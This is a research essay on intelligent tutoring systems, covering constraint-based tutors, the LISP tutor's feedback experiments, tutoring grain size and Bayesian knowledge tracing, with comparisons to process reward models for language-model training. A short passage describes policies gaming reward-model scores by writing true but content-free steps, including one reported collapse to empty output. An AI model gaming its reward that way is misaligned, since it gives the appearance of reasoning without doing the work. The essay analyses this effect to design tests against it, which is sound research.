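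The Seton Hall group's best reply is that the history behind an answer sometimes matters. If the right answer is 70 × (30 − x), a student who writes 70 × 30 − x has forgotten the brackets, and one who writes 70 × 40 − x has made some further mistake. A good teacher would respond differently to each. They also claimed only that a constraint-based tutor needs buggy constraints if it is to give the same advice as a model tracer. That seems right, and it is compatible with Mitrovic and Ohlsson's point that a tutor can find errors without them. Neither comparative study tested whether the more specific advice helps students learn more.

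The Seton Hall group also argued that a tutor without a problem solver can't advise a student on what to do next. In *Problem Solving Support in Constraint-Based Tutors*, Mitrovic, Ohlsson and Martin describe interfaces that provide some of this guidance by displaying the goal structure. Mitrovic's group had also built a constraint-based tutor for data normalization, a step-by-step procedure, which counts against the idea that constraints work only for design tasks. But Mitrovic and Ohlsson conceded in 2015 that, in practice, checking single states of a solution had not caught all student errors, and that they also needed constraints on sequences of events. This brings them closer to the Seton Hall view that the process matters.

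Classroom evidence doesn't settle much. Mitrovic and Ohlsson cite 16 studies in support of SQL-Tutor's effectiveness, but the Seton Hall group had objected that two early ones compared volunteers with students who hadn't volunteered and gave no scores from before the course. In *Further Commentary on Weitz, Durnin and More Generally Deep Infrastructures in TICL*, Scandura endorsed a later call for more scientifically valid comparisons and for developers to publish their tutors' rules. He thought nobody could compare the systems at all without those details.

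### The cost of coverage

Either kind of tutor makes fewer mistakes if its developers write more rules or constraints, but this takes time. Aleven cites an estimate, based on real projects, of 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled labor for each hour of instruction. Rules are also easy to get wrong. One sample rule in the 2003 comparison sets angle B equal to angle A in a triangle where sides AB and AC are equal, but it should set B equal to C.

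Example-tracing tutors are a cheaper alternative that dispenses with general rules. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009), in *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe how an author makes one:

1. Lay out the exercise on the screen by dragging and dropping its parts.
2. Solve it there in each of the ways a student might, while the program records the steps as branching paths in a "behavior graph".
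3. Add hints and messages for common errors, and loosen the paths, for instance by allowing steps in a different order.
4. Turn the finished exercise into a template for others of the same form.

The tutor then compares a student's steps with the graph. Authors don't need to program, and over 400 people had used the tools by 2009. Aleven and colleagues estimate that the method cuts development time by a factor of 4 to 8, which would mean 25 to 75 hours per hour of instruction. They developed the tools themselves and compared the method with historical estimates for other projects, so the saving on any given tutor could be quite different.

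The saving comes partly from giving up generality. A rule for common denominators covers any pair of fractions, but a recorded path covers only one exercise and the variations its author thought to allow. Aleven and colleagues accept that rule-based tutors are more flexible, but say that many exercises don't need the flexibility. That is reasonable for a worksheet with three sensible methods, but recorded paths would be a poor choice for problems where good solvers keep finding new methods.

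Another way to save labor is to have a program learn the general knowledge from examples. ASPIRE, a tool for building constraint-based tutors, derives constraints from solutions that an author supplies. In one study it reproduced 90% of the constraints in existing tutors, but that figure doesn't measure how many wrong solutions the resulting tutor would accept. If the missing 10% includes the only constraint against a common error, the tutor will often accept solutions that contain that error.

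### An unfamiliar line in a reward model

PRMs rely much more on learning from examples, and their developers never write down a default for unfamiliar lines. A PRM has to score every line, and the score it gives an unfamiliar one depends on its training.

Like a constraint-based tutor, a PRM trained mainly to find errors should score a line well unless something in it looks wrong. "We now simplify the equation with care" contains no error, and neither does a restatement of the problem. A policy trained on these scores could learn to write more such lines and fewer that make specific claims. In at least one experiment, a policy collapsed to producing empty text.

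Suppose the developers train a PRM mainly to recognize good steps, using solutions that follow standard methods. A line scores well if it resembles those steps, so the exterior angle of 115° may score badly even though it is correct. A policy trained on these scores would learn to use the standard methods, even on problems where another method works better.

A PRM trained to find errors should therefore over-reward text that asserts little, and one trained to recognize familiar good steps should under-reward unusual valid ones. Most real PRMs probably mix the two kinds of training, so a fair test would train one of each, starting from the same language model and using the same problems. Both would then score correct solutions that use unusual methods, and copies of ordinary solutions in which true but empty remarks replace some of the working. Each PRM's scores for ordinary valid steps would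 serve as its baseline. The first half of the prediction fails if, relative to these baselines, the error-finding PRM scores the empty remarks no higher than the other PRM does, and the second half fails if the same is true of the unusual steps. The remarks have to be true because an error-finding PRM should mark down false ones.

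## Feedback on answers, on steps and on parts of steps

A program that only checks final answers needs little more than an answer key, but a tutor that judges steps needs rules or constraints that can take months to write. The extra work is worthwhile only if students learn more or faster from feedback on steps. Anderson's group tested this fairly directly with the LISP tutor, and later researchers asked whether feedback on even smaller pieces of reasoning would help more.

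### Four versions of the LISP tutor

The group compared the standard tutor, which made students correct each error at once, with the three freer versions it had built. Everyone attempted the same exercises over five lessons, from the basics to recursion. Students then took one test on paper and another at a computer without the tutor. Anderson and colleagues give these results:

| Version | Feedback on errors | Time on exercises | Exercises solved | Mean test score |
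|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | At once, with forced correction | Shortest | All | 55% |
| Error flagging | At once, in bold type, with no forced correction | Second shortest | All | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | When the student asked | Third shortest | All | 58% |
| Answer check only | None, except whether the program was correct | Longest | 75% | 43% |

The first three groups did about equally well, and all did reliably better than the group that could only check its answers. Earlier advice mainly saved time. Students with only the answer check took about three times as long as those with immediate feedback.

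Anderson and colleagues' view that the unsolved exercises account for the gap in scores fits the numbers surprisingly well. The fourth group scored almost exactly 42%, which is three quarters of the 56% average for the three groups with advice. That is the score to expect if students learned the same amount from a solved exercise with or without advice, and nothing from an unsolved one. The match could be partly luck, since the unsolved exercises were presumably harder and weaker students presumably left more of them.

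The result did not fit ACT*, the theory behind the tutor. According to ACT*, students form new rules from their memory of working through a problem, so a late correction should have made learning harder. The group later dropped this claim. In the revised theory, ACT-R, students learn from the finished solution, regardless of how they reached it.

The experiment was probably too small to show that the timing of advice has no effect on learning. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, describe the same four conditions and pattern of results. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, list that study as having 40 students, 30 with advice and 10 without. With about ten students in each group, a difference between two groups would have to be roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A smaller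 but still useful advantage for one of the three versions could easily have gone undetected.

The versions also differed less in practice than in design. Students with error flagging fixed 80% of flagged errors immediately, much as the standard tutor would have required. Students with feedback on demand usually didn't ask for any until they had a complete draft. They scored as well as the others, so advice on the steps of a finished draft seems to have taught them about as much as advice during the writing taught the others.

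The group's 1990 experiment had found no such differences, but it used only easy exercises. Corbett and Anderson predicted then that harder exercises would produce differences in time but not in test scores. They were right about time and, among the three groups that received advice, about scores.

The 1990 experiment also suggests that feedback mattered more to weaker students. The less help students had received, the more their scores on the first test depended on general ability, as measured by later tests. Students without the tutor rated the exercises as easier than students with immediate feedback did (2.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), perhaps because they didn't notice errors that nobody pointed out. Their sense of how well they had learned the material had little to do with their test scores.

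### Explanations and the time they save

Feedback can also explain each error as well as mark it. Anderson's group compared LISP students who received explanations with students who were told only that they were wrong. The students who received explanations made errors on 15% of steps, compared with 22% for the others, and corrected 65% of their errors on the next attempt, compared with 38%. But they learned no more. They scored 90% on a quiz straight afterwards and 76% on the final exam, compared with 91% and 80% for the others, and neither difference was significant.

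Jean McKendree got a similar result with the geometry tutor at first. She then rewrote the messages to fit each problem closely, and in a second study these improved final achievement as well as progress through the exercises. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because of how much the students practiced. The LISP students did enough exercises to reach a high standard, so better feedback could only get them there sooner. The geometry students had a fixed and fairly short amount of practice, so better feedback meant they had learned more by the end of it.

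In any comparison of feedback, the same improvement can look like faster learning or better learning, depending on when the experiment ends.

### How much reasoning one response covers

Grain size is how much reasoning one judged step contains. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, a talk on his review of tutoring experiments, measures it roughly by the number of inferences a student makes between one chance for a response and the next. ("ITS" stands for intelligent tutoring systems.) He sorts tutors into four kinds:

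- **Answer-based:** the student works on paper and enters only the final answer.
- **Step-based:** the student enters the working too, and the tutor can respond to each piece. In the physics tutor Andes, drawing a vector or typing an equation is a step.
- **Substep-based:** the tutor can also discuss the reasoning behind a step, usually in typed dialogue.
- **Human:** the tutor can respond to any piece of reasoning, however small.

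One of VanLehn's examples is about a basket of apples, 40% of which have worms and 25% of which are rotten inside. The student has to find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot, assuming the two are independent. The answer is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. A student who overlooks the word "no" will calculate 0.4 × 0.25 and enter 0.10. An answer-based tutor can tell her that 0.10 is wrong. A step-based tutor can flag the line where she wrote "worm and rot". The human tutor in the example goes further and asks, before she has written anything, whether the event combines two simpler ones.

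Finer feedback should work better for two reasons. A student who learns that something is wrong has to search everything she has done since the last response for the mistake, and a short stretch is easier to search. A hint also has to start her on a line of reasoning that reaches the next response, and she is less likely to get lost if that line is short.

Many researchers believed that answer-based tutors raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, intelligent tutors by 1, and human tutors by 2. An effect of 1 would lift an average student to about the 84th percentile. The figure for human tutors came from a 1984 article by Benjamin Bloom, but Kulik and Fletcher point out that the two studies behind it combined tutoring with mastery learning, in which students stay on a unit until they have learned it. Mastery learning without tutors had produced a gain of 1.2 standard deviations.

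### VanLehn's review and the plateau

VanLehn's averages were quite different. Compared with no tutoring, the mean effect was 0.31 for answer-based tutors, 0.76 for step-based tutors, 0.40 for substep-based tutors and 0.79 for human tutors. ("No tutoring" meant teaching the same content without a tutor, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013).) He concluded that the benefit of finer feedback plateaus at the level of steps, with step-based tutors more effective than answer-based ones but about as effective as substep-based and human tutors.

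However, the step-based and answer-based averages come from different sets of experiments, with different students, subjects and tests. The answer-based figure matches that of a 1991 review of 165 studies, while the step-based one is based on 28 effects. It is safer to look at experiments that compared two kinds of tutoring directly. VanLehn lists those too, and the next table shows their results alongside the differences between his averages.

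| Comparison | Difference between averages | Mean effect in direct comparisons | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step over answer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Substep over answer | 0.09 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Human over answer | 0.48 | −0.04 | 1 |
| Substep over step | −0.36 | 0.16 | 11 |
| Human over step | 0.03 | 0.21 | 10 |
| Human over substep | 0.39 | −0.12 | 5 |

The two methods give opposite results about which kind of tutoring is better in three of the six rows. Subtraction makes substep-based tutors look much worse than step-based ones. In direct comparisons, substep-based tutors did slightly better, though none of the 11 effects was statistically reliable. The two methods give similar estimates of the advantage of step-based over answer-based tutoring, but there were only two direct comparisons, and only one was reliable.

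The evidence for the plateau is therefore better than the evidence for the rise before it. But "plateau" may be slightly too strong, since human tutors outperformed step-based tutors by an average of 0.21, and three of the ten effects in that average were reliable. VanLehn's later chapter, *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, calls human tutors "only slightly more effective".

Kulik and Fletcher found a good explanation for the low substep figure. In several of the substep studies, the control students read text taken from the tutor's own dialogues or watched recordings of other students' sessions, so they received much of the tutoring without the interaction. The mean effect in six reports with such controls was only 0.18. Where the controls had ordinary teaching, the mean was 0.60 across 41 studies of step-based tutors and 0.63 across nine studies of substep-based tutors. Moving from steps to substeps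 therefore no longer appears to reduce the effect, but it still adds little.

VanLehn's chapter suggests why human tutors don't do much better. They rarely find out what misconceptions a student has, and when researchers gave them a detailed diagnosis, they typically taught no differently and no more effectively. Tutors mostly notice an error, respond to it and teach the correct method again, which a step-based tutor can do too. For the argument over buggy constraints, this suggests that a precise diagnosis helps the student less than the effort of producing it would imply. A program might use a diagnosis better than a person does, though, and McKendree's rewritten messages did help.

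### Physics with the content held constant

Tutors who talk more with students may also tell them more, so any advantage of dialogue could come from the extra content. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments that kept the content the same. Students answered questions such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun, given that the sun exerts one on the earth.

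In the main experiments, each student read a short textbook and then wrote a brief essay in answer to each question. When an essay left out a necessary idea or got one wrong, the student received one of four kinds of help:

1. a typed conversation with a human tutor
2. a typed conversation with a program called Why2-Atlas
3. a typed conversation with another program, Why2-AutoTutor
4. a passage explaining the point, rewritten from the Why2-Atlas dialogue

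A fifth group read a textbook without answering questions. *Plateau study*, by Hausmann, van de Sande and VanLehn, summarizes the first two experiments. The four groups that wrote essays did not differ reliably, and all four did better than the readers by about one standard deviation.

However, dialogue was reliably better than text, with a large effect, when students who hadn't taken college physics worked on material written for students who had, but not when the material suited the students. A plausible reason is that prepared students can fill the gaps in an explanation themselves, whereas unprepared students need somebody to notice where they are lost. If so, the grain size at which gains level off depends on the learner as well as the subject.

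VanLehn and colleagues found that interactive tutoring in earlier studies usually beat a control condition in which students only read or watched, but usually had no advantage when the control students also solved problems or answered questions. This agrees with the LISP results, where students seemed to learn from the exercises they solved, whatever kind of advice had helped them.

Hausmann and colleagues tried to test the plateau in one experiment, giving physics students a human tutor, the full version of Andes, which gives feedback on steps, or a version that checked only answers. They expected the first two groups to do equally well and the third to do worse. Instead, the full Andes group scored lowest on the multiple-choice test, marginally below the group with human tutors (p = .09). With only 21 students and 45 minutes of practice, this is weak evidence against the plateau. The full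 Andes group had also attempted fewer problems, and the researchers suspected that its students needed longer to learn the interface. Students must enter their steps in a form the program can read, and learning that form leaves less time for physics.

### The algebra tutor and its boxes

A tutor's interface can also limit what students learn to do without it. Anderson's group tried its algebra tutor in school classes in 1987–88 and found no difference between classes that used it and classes that didn't. The tutor divided algebraic procedures into parts and showed them in boxes on the screen, but the test was on paper, where students had to transform an equation line by line.

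On paper, a student goes from 2(x + 3) = 10 to 2x + 6 = 10 in one line. A boxed version might ask her to enter 2 × x, 2 × 3 and their sum separately. She could complete every box correctly without seeing what to write when the boxes were gone. Anderson and colleagues thought this mismatch was the main reason the tutor failed.

They also mention another explanation, which they consider less important, that some of the students were learning to manipulate symbols quite well without help and others were hardly involved in the class at all. No experiment gave similar students the same tutor with ordinary lines in place of boxes, so the explanation based on the boxes is plausible but untested. A later tutor for algebra word problems did well in the laboratory, and its exercises corresponded more obviously to the paper test. But word problems are also harder, which left the tutor more room to help.

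Unfamiliar steps don't always prevent transfer. The group's geometry tutor displayed a proof as a graph, with the given facts at the bottom and the conclusion at the top, while students normally wrote proofs in two columns. In the 1986–87 school year, students who had a computer to themselves scored about 14 points higher on an 80-point paper test than similar students without the tutor. Their teacher had shown them how the graph related to a two-column proof. Programming students who had chosen commands from a menu could later type them from memory, because the translation was obvious. Transfer seems to depend on whether the learner can tell how to convert the practiced steps into the ones she will need.

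As a result, the group started designing the interface before writing the rules, instead of after, because it believed that students learn to solve problems in a particular interface. It also considered from the beginning where students would have to use the skill.

The choice of test similarly affects published results. In Kulik and Fletcher's 50 evaluations, the median gain from intelligent tutoring was 0.66 standard deviations. The mean was 0.73 on tests written locally, often to match the tutor's aims, but only 0.13 on standardized tests. Kulik and Fletcher don't think this discredits the tutors, since standardized tests may not measure the problem solving that the tutors teach. They also summarize other meta-analyses (reviews that pool the results of many experiments), which found average gains from about 0.05 to 0.58. The highest was in VanLehn's review, and the lowest, for school mathematics,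 was in a review that included several programs that only check answers.

Anderson and colleagues distrusted gains measured in standard deviations. These gains depend on how widely the students' scores are spread, so the same teaching can appear to have a larger effect in a uniform class than in a mixed one. They preferred to fix a level of skill and measure how long students took to reach it.

### What this predicts for reward models

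An outcome reward is like the answer check in the fourth version of the LISP tutor, and a PRM's scores are like the bold type in the second. If the comparison holds, step scores should beat answer scores mainly by making a policy learn faster, the gains should level off once the scored units are small enough, and practice on artificial steps should transfer badly.

To test the first part, one could train copies of the same policy on the same problems, some with an outcome reward and some with step scores, and record how much training each copy needs to reach a given accuracy and how accurate it is when it stops improving. Stopping every run after the same short time would confuse speed with final ability, as in the studies of explanations. Step scores should give a clear lead early on and a small one at the end, except on problems that the policy never solves with an outcome reward. On those,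 step scores could also raise final accuracy, much as the LISP students with advice finished exercises that the others had to abandon. The prediction fails if step scores don't speed up learning, or if their final advantage is just as large on problems that both policies were solving during training.

For the second part, other copies would receive scores on paragraphs, lines and parts of lines. The prediction fails if accuracy keeps rising about as much with each finer division. This is the riskiest part of the comparison. Gains in tutoring probably level off because a student who knows which line is wrong can often work out the rest herself. A policy can't reflect on a low score in that way, so it may keep benefiting from finer scores when a student no longer would.

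The third part needs two more copies, one trained on solutions written in ordinary lines and the other on solutions that fill in a fixed template, with each box scored separately. Both would then solve new problems in ordinary lines. If the copy trained on the template does as well as the other, the algebra tutor's trouble doesn't carry over.

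## Knowledge tracing: estimating mastery from right and wrong steps

A student who writes a correct line may understand the rule behind it or may have been lucky. Tutors use knowledge tracing to choose the next exercise, and it has to allow for both possibilities. Albert Corbett and John Anderson gave the standard account in 1995. Researchers now usually call it Bayesian knowledge tracing, after Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

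The procedure assumes that a student has either learned a rule or not, with nothing in between, and that she never forgets a rule she has learned. The only evidence is whether she got the step right each time the rule applied. Normally her first attempt is the one that counts, and a request for a hint counts as a wrong attempt, so she gets no credit for copying the answer from a hint. Four probabilities connect what she knows with what she writes:

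| Symbol | Name | Probability that | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Initial knowledge | she knows the rule before she first has to use it | 0.3 |
| T | Learning rate | she learns the rule at any one opportunity to use it, if she doesn't know it yet | 0.1 |
| G | Guess | she gets the step right without knowing the rule | 0.2 |
| S | Slip | she gets the step wrong despite knowing the rule | 0.1 |

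### Three right steps

Suppose 1,000 students are about to expand brackets for the first time. With the example values, 300 of them know the rule. Of these, 270 write the right line and 30 slip. Of the 700 who don't know it, 140 guess the right line and 560 get it wrong. So 410 students write the right line, and 270 of them (66%) already knew the rule. A tenth of the other 140 then learn it from the exercise, so 284 of the 410 now know it. After one right step, the estimate for each of these students is therefore 0.69.

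Of the 590 students who got the line wrong, 30 already knew the rule and another 56 learned it from the exercise. The estimated probability that one of these students now knows the rule is therefore 86 out of 590, or about 0.15. The procedure assumes that a student is as likely to learn from a wrong step as from a right one.

The same calculation works for any starting estimate. If L is the estimate before the step and L′ the estimate after the evidence but before any learning, then:

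```
after a right step:   L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
after a wrong step:   L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]
after either:         new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T
```

| Steps so far | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.69 |
| Right, right | 0.92 |
| Right, right, right | 0.98 |
| Right, right, right, wrong | 0.89 |
| Wrong | 0.15 |
| Wrong, right | 0.49 |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.83 |
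| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.96 |

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) explains how a successor of the LISP tutor used these estimates. Each section of the course introduced a few rules. Students did a fixed set of exercises and then extra ones until the estimate for every rule had reached 0.95, which the tutor treated as mastery. A "skill meter" showed a bar for each rule, with a checkmark once the student had mastered it. In the example, she would get the checkmark after her third right step.

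Some tutors treat a skill as mastered after several right answers in a row. ASSISTments, a mathematics tutor from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, lets teachers choose how many. In *Detecting the Moment of Learning*, Baker, Goldstein and Heffernan (2010) say this method is very likely less accurate than knowledge tracing, but that some teachers find it easier to understand and control. The two methods can give similar results. With the example values, three right steps in a row always raise the knowledge-tracing estimate above 0.95, however many wrong steps came before. Knowledge tracing is only slightly more lenient, since it also accepts right, right, wrong, right, right.

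Knowledge tracing, the more complicated method, can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, Zhang and MacLellan had 30 simulated students practice fractions under each method. Practice took about 16 to 24 problems of each type when it ended after three right answers in a row, but fewer than five when knowledge tracing with default values decided when to stop. For one skill, knowledge tracing began releasing students from practice when 77% of answers were still wrong. A programming error caused this by updating the estimates for every skill in a problem type whenever a student took any one step. Summer workshops at Carnegie Mellon had used the same code for two years.

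### How well the estimates predicted test scores

Developers get the four values for each rule by fitting the model to earlier students' records. An early version used the same values for every rule, and its predictions correlated only 0.47 with students' accuracy across exercise steps. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, then let the values differ between rules and revised some of the rules. With 25 new students, the correlation rose to 0.71.

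The estimates are meant to predict what a student can do without the tutor, which is harder than predicting steps inside it. If steps are independent, the chance of completing a test exercise is the product of the chances for its steps, as in the product rule for PRM scores. *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (Corbett, Anderson and colleagues, 1994) compared such predictions with students' scores on three tests, and the 2000 paper reports two later comparisons.

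| Study | Test | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, 20 students | 1 | 91% | 92% |
| | 2 | 87% | 76% |
| | 3 | 75% | 66% |
| 1995, 25 students | 1 | 94% | 88% |
| | 2 | 89% | 81% |
| | 3 | 86% | 81% |
| Follow-up, 16 students | 1 | 97% | 98% |
| | 2 | 93% | 90% |
| | 3 | 90% | 85% |

The averages are fairly close, but seven of the nine predictions are too high. The predictions were also less useful for telling students apart. In the 1992 study, students who had needed more exercises to reach mastery did worse on the quiz (r = −0.44). If all of them had mastered the rules, the number of exercises they needed shouldn't have been related to their quiz scores.

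One likely reason is that the four values were averages for a whole group. A slow learner who gets three steps right receives the same estimate as a fast learner, although her right steps are more likely to be luck. The tutor therefore releases her too early and keeps the fast learner too long. The 1994 version adjusted the values for each student according to her errors so far. It converted each probability to odds, multiplied by a personal weight and converted back, so a weight of 2 would raise a learning rate of 0.10 to 0.18. This helped somewhat. On the second test, which mattered most because students had worked to mastery on all its material, the correlation between predictions and scores was now 0.31. But a plain count of each student's errors in the tutor correlated −0.63 with her score, so it was a better predictor of who would struggle.

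*Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) shows that knowledge tracing can treat groups of students unfairly when its assumptions about learning are wrong, and that requiring several right answers in a row before counting a skill as mastered has the same problem.

Working to mastery raised scores. In the 1995 study, 56% of students who worked to mastery got at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of students who did only the required exercises. But the mastery group also did 29 more exercises on average. The comparison shows that extra practice helped, but not that the estimates were a good way to decide who needed it. Testing that would have required a third group that did the same amount of extra practice, assigned without the estimates.

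### Rules that worked only in the tutor

In 1994 Corbett and colleagues considered four explanations for the inflated predictions and found evidence against three. The model wasn't already too optimistic by the end of practice, since it underestimated students' performance on their last exercises in the tutor by about 5%. Students who did badly on the test took longer over it, which suggests that low effort wasn't the cause. Forgetting didn't seem to be the cause either, because performance on a rule didn't depend on how long ago students had learned it. The remaining explanation was that some students had learned rules that worked for the tutor's exercises but failed elsewhere.

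The evidence against low effort is indirect, since slow work can have other causes, but it is easy to see how such rules could arise. LISP has three basic functions for building lists: `cons` puts an item at the front of a list, `append` joins two lists, and `list` makes a new list out of its inputs. The early exercises used only flat lists, with no lists inside them. Corbett and Anderson suggest that students could solve these by looking only at the inputs. For instance, a student might learn to use `cons` for an item and a list, `append` for two lists, and `list` for two items. This works every time with flat lists. Later, she has to make ((a b) c d) from (a b) and (c d). Both inputs are lists, so she uses `append` and gets (a b c d), when she should have used `cons`.

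All the student's early steps were right, and each raised the tutor's estimate that she knew a rule she hadn't learned. Some students may even have relied on the tutor's display for their bad rules. Corbett and colleagues mention a student who picks whichever function doesn't yet have a checkmark in the skill meter. This would often work because the tutor dropped mastered rules from the extra exercises, which left fewer possible answers.

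Their follow-up work supports this explanation. They tested students' knowledge of LISP's functions and data, not their ability to write programs, and found that the model overestimated students with weak factual knowledge the most (r = −0.63). When they added the factual score to the model, its average predictions for the second and third tests came within a point of the actual results. The correlation between individual predictions and scores rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on the second test and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the third. With only 16 students, the exact figures could easily change.

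A later experiment is more convincing because it changed the teaching. One group used the ordinary tutor, and another used a version with extra feedback about what the functions and data structures do. Both groups needed about 39 exercises to reach mastery, so their right and wrong steps gave almost no sign of a difference in learning. But on the test, the ordinary group averaged 86% and the other group 96%. Half of the ordinary group scored at least 90%, compared with 90% of the other group.

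Plotting the records can sometimes reveal a faulty rule. In an algebra exercise, students wrote a formula for the height of a cannonball and then used it to find the height after 5 and 7 seconds. Errors fell from problem to problem, but within each problem they tended to be lower on the second question than on the first, and they rose again at the start of the next problem. Corbett and colleagues concluded that many students answered the second question by repeating what they had just done. The estimated learning rate was 0.44 when they fitted both questions as one rule and 0.22 when they used only the first question in each problem, so counting the repeats as separate evidence had doubled the estimate.

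### One learning curve, two accounts of it

Even when every student learns the right rule, the share of right steps may not reveal how many students know it. Before the nth opportunity, a share (1 − L0)(1 − T)^(n−1) of students still haven't learned the rule. Students who know it are right with probability 1 − S, and the others are right with probability G. The average share of right steps is therefore:

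```
(1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L0)(1 − T)^(n−1)
```

G and L0 appear only in the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L0), so raising one and lowering the other can leave the whole curve unchanged. For the example values, the product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If G is 0.1 and L0 is 0.3875, it is 0.8 × 0.6125, which is also 0.49.

| | More guessing | Less guessing |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L0 | 0.3 | 0.3875 |
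| Students right on the first step | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Students right on the second step | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Estimate after one right step | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Estimate after two right steps | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With the second set of values, the tutor would declare mastery after two right steps instead of three. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) showed this problem using three other sets of values, with guess rates from 0 to 0.53. The three sets produced practically identical curves, but an average student needed eight more opportunities to reach mastery under the third set than under the first. Beck and Chang concluded that no amount of performance data alone could determine what students knew, and that researchers had been wrong to treat accurate predictions as proof of an accurate model of the student.

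van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, derived the formula above and showed that the ambiguity comes from averaging over students, which throws away information. The updates for individual students depend on all four values separately, as long as the record contains both right and wrong steps. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, used an existing theorem about models with hidden states to reach a similar conclusion, that under mild conditions only one set of values fits the full sequences of answers.

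In the example, 41.0% of students are right on the first step and 45.9% on the second under either set of values. But 28.1% are right on both steps if there is more guessing, and 32.5% if there is less, because the same students tend to succeed twice when success depends more on knowledge. A researcher who kept each student's answers together could therefore tell the two cases apart, given enough students. If all four values were unknown, the researcher would need at least three steps from each student, because two steps give only three independent frequencies.

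So Doroudi and Brunskill are right about the mathematics, and Beck and Chang's claim about unlimited data was too strong. But Beck and Chang's practical worry is still valid. They tried the model on 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who had read about 1.95 million words aloud to a program called the Reading Tutor. Their fitting method, expectation-maximization, uses full sequences of answers, but it still gave absurd results for some words. By the fitted values, a child would need 5,306 encounters with "Rome" to master it, and 22,313 with "twist".

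To remedy this, Beck and Chang told the fitting program beforehand which values were plausible. These prior beliefs had the most influence on words with little data. "Rome" now took 16 encounters and "twist" 15. Predictions for new children barely improved, with AUC rising from 0.614 to 0.620 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But the estimates of initial knowledge made more sense, because word frequency in English now accounted for 16% of their variation, up from 1%. This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the children's answers, and because predictive accuracy barely distinguished the more plausible model from the earlier one.

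### When a guess isn't a guess

The fitted values of G and S can also be inconsistent with their meaning as guess and slip probabilities. If they add up to more than 1, students who don't know the rule are more likely to be right than students who do, and a right step becomes evidence that the student doesn't know the rule. Doroudi and Brunskill call this "semantic model degeneracy" and think people have confused it with the identifiability problem. They show that it can arise when students learn in a way the model doesn't allow for. For example, if students improve gradually, the model still has only two states to describe them, so the best fit may class a half-competent student as someone who knows the rule but slips often.

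One solution is to rule out such values in advance. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, require that G and S add up to no more than 1 and that a wrong step always lower the estimate. The second requirement is more debatable, because a student who has just had a mistake corrected may well know more than she did before. It would exclude the example's T, G and S, with which a wrong first step raises an estimate of 0.05 to 0.11 because the allowance for learning adds more than the error subtracts.

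Stricter limits that suit one tutor can exclude correct values for another. Van de Sande reports that Baker, Corbett and Aleven kept both G and S below 0.5 because they thought higher rates made no sense. But Beck and Chang expected a guess rate of about 0.68 for the Reading Tutor, because its speech recognizer often accepted words that children had misread. G covers every way a student can be marked right without knowing the skill, including half-remembered rules, scoring mistakes and help from a neighbor. Corbett and colleagues say such help can make the estimates less valid in high-school computer labs.

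A single guess rate is crude, since a student is surely more likely to be guessing at some steps than at others. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, estimated the guess and slip rates separately for each step. They first looked at what the student did next to judge whether a step was a guess or a slip. They then trained a model to make the same judgement from information available at the time, since a working tutor can't look ahead.

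Later steps can greatly change the estimated chance that an earlier correct step was a guess. In the running example, a student who gets her first step right has a 34% chance of having guessed. That chance rises to 96% if she gets the next two steps wrong and falls to 8% if she gets them both right. These percentages depend on the original four values, though, so any errors in the first model carry over into the labels used to train the second.

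Baker and his co-authors wrote in 2010 that the method had predicted later answers better than ordinary knowledge tracing, but that more recent work suggested it predicted post-test scores worse. Information about slips could still improve predictions of post-test scores if researchers used it differently. Pardos and Heffernan were less positive about the method's predictions of later answers, saying it hadn't done well on tutor data it wasn't fitted to. Better predictions inside a tutor don't guarantee better estimates of what students can do outside it.

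### Neural networks that predict the next answer

In 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues replaced the four values with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. Their model, deep knowledge tracing, reads a student's history of right and wrong answers and predicts whether the next answer will be right. It handles all skills together, so it can learn that success with one makes success with another more likely. It outperformed the Bayesian version and inspired many successors, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas, 2021).

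Part of the neural model's advantage came from comparing it with a very plain version of the older model. In 2016 Mohammad Khajah and colleagues found that Bayesian models performed almost as well once they had some of its flexibility, such as allowing for forgetting and differences in students' ability. Sarsa and colleagues then rebuilt several of the neural models and tested them on seven datasets. The neural models usually beat the traditional ones, but often not by much. On some measures, even baselines with almost no predictive value could beat them. If students get 80% of answers right, for example, a program that always predicts a right answer is 80% accurate.

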